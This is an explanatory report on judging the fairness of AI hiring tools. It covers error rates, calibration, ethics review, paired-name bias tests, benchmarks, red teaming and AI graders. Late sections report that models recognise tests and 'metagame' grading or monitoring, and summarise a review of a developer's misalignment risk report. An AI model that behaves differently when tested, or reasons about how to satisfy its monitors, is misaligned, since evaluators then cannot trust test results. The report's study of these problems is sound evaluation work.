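People who could do the job equally well should have the same chance of an interview, whatever group they belong to. In the example, the model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable men and 40% of suitable women. It is hard to see how an employer could justify the difference to those women.

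Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines giving everyone a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land in those proportions, each room has ten heads. The predictor misses one of the ten in room A and four of the ten in room B.

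Nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly. Their coins' chances of landing heads are closer to one half, so their flips are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, even when the groups have equal base rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly warns that treating a gap in error rates as a sign of a badly designed model is natural but can be a mistake.

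The coin example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it is a poor reason to ignore them. Hedden accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that the rooms in the example differ from race and sex, which have a history of oppression and affect people's lives. In a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics argue that the example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today.

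Hiring also differs from the coin example because a vendor can usually learn more about an applicant, while nobody can learn more about a coin's chances than its label gives. If women are harder to assess because career breaks hide their experience, the vendor can ask about that experience or set a short practical test. A gap in error rates is then a reason to collect better evidence about the group with the higher error rate.

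### The case for calibration

Calibration is the only one of the eleven statistical standards Hedden considers that the coin predictor always meets. The argument for it is that a score should be equally good evidence for everyone. If a score of 70 meant a 70% chance of success for men and 85% for women, a recruiter who treated all 70s alike would underrate women.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that we do not hold ordinary hiring to this standard. Few people would call an interviewer unfair merely because their rating of "strong candidate" predicted success slightly better for one group than another. He sees no reason to judge an algorithm differently. This argument may give too much weight to current habits, though, since employers seldom keep the records that would reveal such a difference.

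A more serious problem is that calibration guarantees little. In the example, 25% of the female applicants are suitable. If the vendor ignored their résumés and gave every woman a score of 25, the scores would be calibrated, but with a cut-off of 50 no woman would get an interview. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

It is also hard to check. The model in the example selects 300 men, of whom 225 are suitable, and 120 women, of whom 90 are suitable. Both groups are 75% suitable, so an employer that followed up only the people it selected would find nothing wrong. Among those it rejected, however, 12.5% of the women were suitable and only 3.6% of the men, so a rejection is much weaker evidence that a woman is unsuitable than that a man is.

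### Choosing a standard for the résumé screener

For warehouse jobs, equal false negative rates across groups are the best aim, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses much more than an employer does by interviewing an unsuitable one. Until the employer has interviewed enough rejected applicants to estimate those rates, it should treat unequal selection rates as a warning that needs an explanation. Calibration matters most if recruiters see the scores, since they will probably interpret a score of 70 the same way for every applicant.

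A screener that meets a fairness standard may still be unfit to use. A model could pass every comparison between men and women while rejecting suitable applicants of both sexes equally often for no good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a view that an algorithm can be unfair simply because it is inaccurate or obscure, regardless of how it treats different groups. An ethicist with this view would ask whether the screener is accurate enough to justify rejecting people without reading their résumés. Sometimes the right decision is to stop, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model after a pilot.

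### Asking the people affected

A common objection is that ethicists' values differ from the public's. A philosopher may care most about false negatives, while applicants care more about getting a reply. One answer is to ask applicants what matters to them before choosing a test.

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) is based on interviews with 40 people connected with Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works. Jobindex's software suggests candidates to recruiters from a database of more than 160,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers asked the interviewees what fairness meant to them, then asked how they would judge whether an imagined list of 20 suggested candidates was fair.

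Most thought that equally qualified people should have the same chance, whatever their age, sex or origin. Several wanted the list to reflect the mix of qualified people available, so that if 5 of 25 qualified people were women, about one in five people on the list would be women. Only one person fully supported equal quotas. Some job seekers wanted employers to tell them why they had been turned down, a concern the usual measures don't cover.

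These answers influenced a later study of gender bias in recruiting, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which followed Kaya and Bogers in using conditional demographic parity. This measure compares selection rates within a category of people instead of across everyone. For the résumé screener, the category might be applicants with a forklift licence, if the job really requires one.

The interviews also show how hard it is to recruit the right people. Of the 40 interviewees, 26 worked for the agency and only nine were job seekers, seven of them men. The researchers found the job seekers through a survey of 246 people, 30% of whom said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work. Most of the companies the researchers approached had no time or interest, and only five took part.

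Consulting the people affected by a system cannot replace ethical judgement. Agency staff reported that some client companies did not want women with small children. When the researchers described a search for an IT manager that ranked only men at the top, some interviewees assumed the men must be better qualified. An ethicist should take people's experience of a system seriously without treating every preference as a justification. The fairest arrangement is probably to let affected people add harms and groups to the assessment, and to require the assessors to explain in writing why they reject any suggestion.

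### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Most of the evidence on whether structured ethics review has any effect concerns research projects rather than hiring. American universities have boards that protect people who take part in studies, but under federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. In 2020 Stanford created a separate review for harm to society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran it, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

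Researchers applying for certain AI grants wrote a statement describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they would address each. At least two academics from different fields read every proposal that the funder wanted to support. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and sent comments, and the full panel considered the most worrying proposals. The university released the money only after the review was complete.

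The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for further work on 16. It eventually supported all of them. One team was building an AI tutor that would learn to keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that the tutor might do this by concentrating on students who were unlikely to drop out anyway, and that these students tend to be better off. The team promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout, to test the tutor with diverse groups, and to design it for classrooms with a teacher present.

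In a survey covering 23 of the 35 smaller projects, 58% of responses indicated that the review had influenced the project's design. With so few responses, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. In interviews with 16 researchers, however, only four could name something they had changed, and two of those changes were large. One engineering team reconsidered its whole study of sensors in buildings and put privacy first. Six other researchers were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to influence how the projects developed. One could not act on the panel's advice because data collection was already finished.

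All of this relies on researchers' own accounts, and some had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of a review. A study of a different review process suggests that researchers can later abandon such promises. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from a leading AI conference after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. It compared 446 of these papers with the versions submitted or published elsewhere. In 217 the authors had done nothing about the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures. In 25 cases that the study examined closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

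Timing probably explains part of the difference. Stanford reviewed projects before they began and controlled their funding, while conference reviewers saw finished work and lost their influence once they rejected it. So the vendor should bring in an ethicist before it chooses its training records, and the employer should make payment depend on the promised changes.

The Stanford panel also faced the question of who gave it the authority to judge what is ethical. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the best safeguard is a panel of respected academics from across the university. Such a panel may well be competent, but it does not represent the people a project might harm, and the review's designers call the absence of community members an obvious limitation. By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, and Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported that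 panels had criticised 26% of its projects for excluding affected communities.

### When review becomes a checklist

Researchers who have to pass a review may learn to satisfy the form instead of thinking about the problem. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some, and proposes reviewing projects again afterwards. One Stanford researcher described the last round of questions as "busy work". Others wanted more structure because an open-ended question about what might go wrong gave them little help, so Stanford added common risks and example solutions to its instructions.

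A checklist is a useful start if someone else examines the answers. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to this European Union research programme filled in an ethics checklist, and independent experts then screened many of the proposals.

The questions also need testing. Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, developed a survey of more than 150 questions, divided among technical, legal, personnel and other staff, and revised it after using it on real systems. They had originally asked whether the organisation had an automated process for checking data. A "yes" sounded reassuring but could mean that no person ever looked, so they added "with human oversight" to the question. They also changed a question about whether the data represented "the reality you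 are trying to reflect" to ask about the population where the organisation will use the system.

One of those systems resembled a résumé screener. It used 64 pieces of information to predict how far each job seeker was from finding work, then sorted them into three categories. Early on, people worried that it would discriminate against groups such as foreign-born women. The assessment identified nine serious and likely risks. In response, the organisation changed what caseworkers saw on screen, wrote statements of the system's purpose and added explanations of its results. It also set up a permanent ethics group.

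Felländer and colleagues present this as a success, after which the organisation could use the system more widely. They also acknowledge that a method based on self-assessment can wrongly confirm that it works. The fixes they describe would help caseworkers understand the system, but none of them measures how it treats foreign-born women. The assessment also concluded that the organisation still needed an approach to fairness for its future systems. An ethicist who had put foreign-born women in the first row of a table would have asked for their error rates before anyone expanded the system.

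## How language models are tested for bias with paired prompts and expert red teams

Suppose the vendor replaces its scoring model with a language model that writes a short summary of each résumé for the recruiter, who then decides whom to interview. The summaries have no cut-off score, so the vendor cannot calculate a selection rate from the model's output alone. Bias may appear in an adjective, an omitted qualification or a last sentence that expresses doubt about the candidate.

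Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for this kind of bias in nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. They varied the names on invented résumés to suggest different races and sexes, then separated the facts in each summary from the praise and criticism. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the praise and criticism changed subtly, mainly in the most extreme summaries and especially in those by open-source models. An analyst who compared only the average tone could easily miss this, even though an unusually warm or cold summary is the most likely to change a recruiter's mind.

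*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers of general-purpose models disclose what they know about a system's context and suppliers, and test the system with different designs and inputs. It avoids setting a target such as the four-fifths threshold because these developers cannot foresee every use. The advice is reasonable for them, but the résumé vendor has less excuse for not setting a target, since it knows exactly what its customers use the product for.

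### How a paired-prompt experiment works

The tester makes two copies of a résumé and changes only the name, so that one appears to come from a man and the other from a woman. Each copy goes to the model in a separate conversation with the same instructions. The tester can ask the model to recommend either an interview or a rejection, so that the outcomes are easy to count.

One pair proves nothing. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may recommend an applicant in the morning and reject the same résumé in the afternoon. A name can also suggest age or social class as well as sex or race. The tester therefore uses many résumés, many names for each group and several runs of each prompt. Suppose 2,000 pairs give these results:

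| The model's recommendations | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Interview both | 500 |
| Reject both | 1,300 |
| Interview only the man | 130 |
| Interview only the woman | 70 |

The model recommends 31.5% of the men and 28.5% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.90. In a real hiring round, this ratio would pass the four-fifths guideline, and the employer might attribute the gap to differences in experience. Here the paired candidates have the same experience, so either the name or chance caused the gap. Chance is unlikely, because a significance test for paired data, which uses only the 200 pairs with different outcomes, gives z = (130 − 70) / √200 ≈ 4.2.

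The tester should also send the model some pairs with the same name on both copies. If the two decisions differ in about 140 of 2,000 identical pairs, most of the 200 split decisions above are probably noise, and the name accounts for the imbalance between 130 and 70. If they differ in only 20, names are changing many decisions in both directions. Those changes could cancel out, giving an impact ratio of 1.0 even though some people lost interviews because of their names. In a simulation where another language model judged the applicants, Nghiem and colleagues found that the summaries turned a one-sided harm into this two-way instability, which ordinary fairness audits might not detect.

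A paired test detects only bias triggered by the detail the tester changes. A test that changes only the name would miss the résumé screener's penalty for career breaks, because both copies would contain the same break. To find that penalty, the tester needs pairs with equal total experience, one with a two-year gap and one without. To check for bias against blind applicants, the tester needs the same résumé in two file formats. A hazard analysis or an ethicist's table of affected groups is a better source of these pairs than a list of common first names.

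If the model writes summaries instead of recommendations, recruiters can rate them without seeing the names. The tester then compares the ratings within each pair, looking at the extremes as well as the average, and checks whether either summary left out a relevant fact.

### What name experiments have found

Economists used paired résumés to test human employers long before anyone tested language models this way. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha, and those with White-sounding names received more calls. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts their approach to test how models judge men and women. It also cites a finding that 19% of job applicants have changed their names, mainly because they feared discrimination.

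Researchers can now run far larger experiments, because they can give a model any number of similar résumés without the earlier ones affecting its later responses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. A second comparison used 48,048 pairs to test for gender bias. If the model treated the two applicants differently in 5% of the race pairs, a gap of about 0.3 percentage points between the two groups would be statistically significant, whether or not it mattered in practice.

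Large experiments have not given a simple answer to how biased the models are. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which applies the paired method to medical cases and six families of models, describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that should make readers cautious about any single audit. Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. They published their planned comparisons in advance, and none of the 36 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking for a ranking of several applicants instead of a rating of each one changed the results about as much as the applicants' apparent race or sex did.

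In the other study, Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. A signal might be a name or an explicit statement. The signals changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so both the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal.

The null result from Vohra and Ravikiran is good evidence that not all current models show large, consistent effects of names, but it is much weaker evidence about other signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which models made racist judgements from dialect alone, and another study in which nine open-weight models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés with identifying details removed. Deleting names is therefore a weak safeguard. The vendor should test several signals and report the results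 for each separately, since an average could hide a strong reaction to one of them.

People ask chatbots about all kinds of topics, so testing them for bias requires a broader search. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that writes questions, changes a trait such as sex in each one, and has a second model judge the answers. When a question produces bias, the system writes variations on it and explores related topics. For example, it found that sex bias was more likely in questions about parental care. The judge ignores bias that the user asked for and differences that are relevant to the question, so it does not count ordinary medical advice about pregnancy as discrimination. This method is good at finding examples of bias, but its results do not measure how often ordinary users encounter it, because the search deliberately concentrates on bad cases.

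### Question-based benchmarks

Many developers also use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, because it costs little money to run and lets them compare models. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) contains 58,492 questions covering nine demographic traits and two combinations of traits, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025). Each question has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown".

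A question in this style might begin, "A man and a woman started work at the warehouse. Who struggled with the lifting?" The text doesn't give the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Another version adds that the man had hurt his back and dropped two boxes. Now the right answer is the man, and a model that still answers "the woman" is following a stereotype despite the facts in the text.

*PakBBQ* (2025), a version of the benchmark adapted to Pakistan, gives the scoring formulas. When the text contains the answer, the bias score is

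s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

A score of 1 means every such answer fits the stereotype, −1 means every one goes against it, and 0 means an even split. When the text does not contain the answer, the formula multiplies this score by the share of questions the model got wrong, so a model that usually answers "unknown" scores near zero.

The second formula can give very different models the same score. Suppose model A answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 80 of the other 100. Its score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Model B answers "unknown" only 500 times, and 280 of its other answers are stereotyped, so its score is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. Model A rarely guesses but is strongly biased when it does, while model B guesses half the time with a slight bias. A model that picked answers at random would score close to zero, so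 a bias score means little without accuracy figures.

Scores can also change with the wording of the instructions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on BBQ with 22 combinations of prompts. It averaged repeated runs so that random variation in the model's wording would not explain the differences.

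| BBQ category and question type | Score closest to zero | Score furthest from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity, answer in the text | 0.074 | 0.256 |
| Disability, answer not in the text | 0.011 | 0.170 |
| Age, answer not in the text | 0.112 | 0.320 |
| Gender identity, answer not in the text | −0.002 | 0.092 |

A developer could report almost no bias about disability with one set of instructions and a score about 16 times as high with another. Larger models' scores may vary less with the instructions, but a developer can't show that this is true of its own model by publishing one score from one prompt.

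Even a stable score may not predict behaviour in use. BBQ offers three answers, including "unknown", but the résumé model has to describe each applicant. A model that has learned to choose "unknown" on the test can still call a woman "supportive" and an equally experienced man "a leader". BBQ has also been public since 2022, so a model may have learned from its questions. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that the model will treat applicants fairly, though a bad score is still a useful warning.

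### What developers report in their system cards

Developers publish system cards or model cards that describe how they tested a new model. These cards contain little that an employer could use to judge a résumé screener.

The bias section of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes a test of "first-person fairness", which means fairness to the person using the chatbot. A user might get different advice, for example, because their name suggests a man or a woman. Such fairness is important for a chatbot with a billion users, but in hiring the applicant is not the user, so a model could treat every recruiter fairly and still be unfair to the applicants they ask about.

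None of the first nine sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is devoted to bias. They cover subjects such as resistance to misuse, health, false statements, and whether the model obeys restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts biological, chemical and cyber risks near the front. These priorities are understandable for models with such strong hacking abilities.

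Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes "bias and integrity" in its standard safety tests, along with user wellbeing and requests that might break the company's rules. It describes the overall results as mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5, but that assessment covers too many subjects to be a finding about bias. The new model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

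Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test that the company ran on six models with thousands of prompts. Anthropic wants a model to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test resembles a paired experiment that varies the names in prompts, except that it varies political viewpoints instead. It does not measure how a model treats women or disabled people.

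Google's cards are harder to follow because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its approach to testing content safety. Reusing a method is sensible because it makes results comparable, but readers need results for the model they plan to use.

A vendor's own instructions can also make a model behave differently from what its card describes. Anthropic found that safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. An instruction such as "be critical of unexplained gaps" could make a model that screens résumés worse, even if the underlying model's card reports good results.

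### How expert red teaming works

Paired prompts and benchmarks test for problems that someone has already thought of. In expert red teaming, specialists use their knowledge of the people and work involved to look for other problems.

The organisation first recruits people who know the harm in question, including some who have experienced it. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle mental-health conversations, began with a panel of ten that included clinicians, researchers, two AI developers, and people who had seen human therapists and also used AI for support. The panel first decided to test whether a model could hold a safe and competent conversation while exploring the risk, rather than only whether it could detect a crisis. Engineers working alone might well have chosen to test only crisis detection, because it is easier to score.

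Each specialist then gets a harm to look for and a kind of user to imitate. For the résumé model, an expert on disability might submit résumés that mention a guide dog or a period of illness. A recruiter might ask for "someone who will fit in with a young team" and check whether the model then scores older applicants lower. The specialists continue for several messages because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply once the user rephrases it.

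Before judging the answers, the team writes a scoring guide that defines what counts as a failure and how serious each kind is. For example, an invented weakness might be serious and an irrelevant mention of age minor. At least two experts score each answer separately and then discuss their differences. *K-Bench* similarly uses independent ratings from clinicians to reach a consensus for each conversation.

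Finally, the team sends the developer the exact prompts and answers, the model version, and an explanation of the harm. The developer fixes what it can and keeps the prompts to run again on later versions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way, using jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that testers had found earlier. Contracts determine what the experts may see and publish.

Red teaming can show that a failure happens, but it doesn't measure how often. If the disability expert gets 12 bad summaries from 40 attempts, the employer should not expect 30% of its summaries to be bad, because the expert was trying to cause failures. OpenAI gives the same warning about its hardest safety tests, which it builds from cases its existing models handled badly.

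### HealthBench and the work with mental-health clinicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, turns doctors' judgement into a test that developers can run repeatedly. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that it drew on 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries and contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own scoring guide. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, and the guides contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

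A scoring guide for answers to a user with chest pain might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting a home remedy first. An answer that suggests a home remedy and then an ambulance, without asking about other symptoms, would earn 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. The criteria show the doctors' reasons, so another doctor can dispute the 8-point penalty without rejecting the whole test.

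An overall score can still hide a weakness in one field. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use HealthBench in their published health testing, and that a lab with a high score may therefore appear competent in psychiatry. It worked with clinicians to pick out the 610 conversations relevant to mental health, about 12% of the benchmark, and compared 20 models on them. A model that scored 20 points lower on these conversations than on the rest would lose only about 2.4 points overall.

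OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also worked with more than 170 mental-health specialists to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards support. By OpenAI's own measurements, the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standard by 65–80%. In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, while most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies.

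An independent evaluation by Transluce supports the view that models have improved. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours, then ran over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models still sometimes helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, so those models' results may differ from what most people saw in the apps.

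How well experts agree depends on what they are judging. Clinicians using a detailed guide can be fairly consistent about whether a chatbot responded safely to signs of suicide risk, but they are less likely to agree about what makes a good answer in general. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that experts rarely agree on which responses are safe. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that some of this disagreement comes from different views of good care rather than carelessness. If one clinician wants a chatbot to direct a distressed person to a crisis line at once and another worries that this would end the conversation, averaging their ratings could produce a standard that neither would accept.

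### Checking AI graders against experts

Experts cannot read a million answers, so developers use another language model as the grader. Testers check the grader by comparing its scores with experts' scores on a sample of answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench and found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This comparison is a fair test of whether the grader can stand in for one more doctor, but it does not show that the grader is reliable on questions where doctors disagree.

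A high rate of agreement can also conceal the errors that matter most. Suppose clinicians judge 50 of 1,000 answers to be dangerous. An AI grader flags 20 of these and no others. It agrees with the clinicians on 970 answers, or 97%, but misses 30 of the 50 dangerous ones. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, makes the problem easier to see:

κ = (0.97 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.56

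Here 0.932 is the agreement that the grader and the clinicians would reach by chance if each flagged the same number of answers as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The tester should still report the 30 missed answers separately, because even kappa gives a missed danger and a false alarm equal weight.

AI graders do best with narrow, explicit questions. On suicide risk, a grader using the clinicians' guide can match the clinicians' consensus about as closely as the clinicians match one another. Graders do worse with open-ended counselling answers, which they tend to rate too highly, and they miss safety problems that experts notice. A fluent, sympathetic answer can contain bad medical advice, and a grader not specifically told to look for it may give the answer a high score for its tone.

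A grader may also favour answers that resemble its own. *HealthBench-Psych* used three graders from different companies, which makes it easier to spot a judgement that only one of them makes. All three can still make the same mistake, so this doesn't replace a check by experts. Transluce compared its graders with human labels and published more than a million of their judgements, along with the conversations, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

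Simple mistakes in running a test can also make its results wrong. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. If the résumé vendor relies on automated grading, someone should read a sample of answers and grades after every change to the model, the grader or the instructions.

### When a model recognises a test

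All these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in normal use. Suppose a model recognises 40% of test prompts as tests and gives unbiased answers to those, but shows bias in 5% of its other answers. The test will give a bias rate of 3%, and repeating it won't bring the figure closer to 5%.

Recent models can recognise when they are being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript of its automated behaviour tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested had affected something it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, but cheema points out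 that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the other results.

OpenAI measures a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. In the worse cases, the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI counts only written reasoning, so it can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. The company also warns that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

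These figures come from tests of whether models follow rules and obey their overseers, and they may not carry over to bias tests. But a crude bias test is easy to recognise. Two résumés in one prompt, identical except for the names Emily and Lakisha, look like an experiment to anyone who has read about the original study, and that study is described many times in the text language models are trained on.

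The tester can make the model less likely to recognise the test by putting each copy of the résumé in a separate conversation, using ordinary names and adding the details and errors found in real résumés. The tester can also run some pairs with a statement that the exercise is a test and others without one. If the gap between men and women shrinks when the model is told about the test, the other results probably understate the bias. If the gap doesn't shrink, they may still understate it, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

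The employer can test the model further than the developer can, because it controls the setting where the model is used. It can mix paired résumés with real applications, record the model's summaries, and remove the invented applicants before a recruiter contacts anyone.

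## How reliable expert assessments are and what they have changed

The evidence only partly supports two hopes an employer has when it commissions an expert assessment of its résumé screener: that other experts would have reached much the same conclusions, and that acting on those conclusions will reduce unfair rejections.

### How far experts agree about AI risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without publicly giving way to a senior colleague. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. To qualify, they needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications.

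The experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI-enabled weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI decisions that are hard to explain. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert might give 10 points to "negligible", 20 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. This method is more informative than the single severity score in an FMEA, because two people who both answer "substantial" may have very different views of the worst case.

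Assuming nobody takes new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill in cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, affordable precautions, that average fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

An average can hide wide disagreement. If half the experts said 3% and the other half said 40%, the average would be 21.5%, which none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues found that, when judging severity, experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was.

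The panel agreed more about who is exposed to harm and who should prevent it. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts generally rated users and the public as most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose models as most responsible. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

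Part of this contrast comes from how medians work. A median of 5 requires about half the experts to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can come from a group split between 1s and 5s. The same ambiguity can arise whenever a team combines its ratings of harms. A "medium" in the résumé screener's risk table may mean that everyone sees a moderate problem, or that half the team sees a serious one and the other half sees none. The team should record each person's rating before it calculates an average.

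The order of the risks also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when they chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth when they rated severity. Only 26.8% of them put the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three.

These are final ratings, so they do not show how much the experts converged between rounds. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but makes it hard to tell a considered judgement from an answer the expert did not reconsider.

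The sample also has limits. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, 68% were men, and only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Other participants volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, do. Even perfect agreement among the experts would not show that they were right, and nobody can yet check their forecasts for 2030.

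Experts agree more when the task is narrow, as clinicians do when they use a detailed guide to judge a chatbot's response to suicide risk, than when they have to think of the problems themselves, as the two analysts in the hiring trial did.

### How raters' backgrounds affect their judgement

Some disagreement depends on who is rating. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people of varied backgrounds and political views how toxic they found online posts. Some posts contained anti-Black language, and others were written in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Conservative raters, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call the anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call the posts in dialect toxic. A filter trained on their ratings could let abuse through and remove harmless posts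 by Black users.

These raters were members of the public, and experts with a scoring guide would probably differ less. But guides leave room for judgement. Suppose ten people review the language model's résumé summaries, and one summary says that an applicant "may find a young team challenging". Eight see nothing wrong, while the two who are over 50 call it age bias. A majority vote would discard the objection, and adding ten more reviewers under 50 would only make the majority larger. The team should report such splits and ask those who objected why, because they may have noticed something the others missed.

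### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Two assessors can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), on the catastrophic risks from its models, concluded that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report bases this conclusion on the claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

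Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

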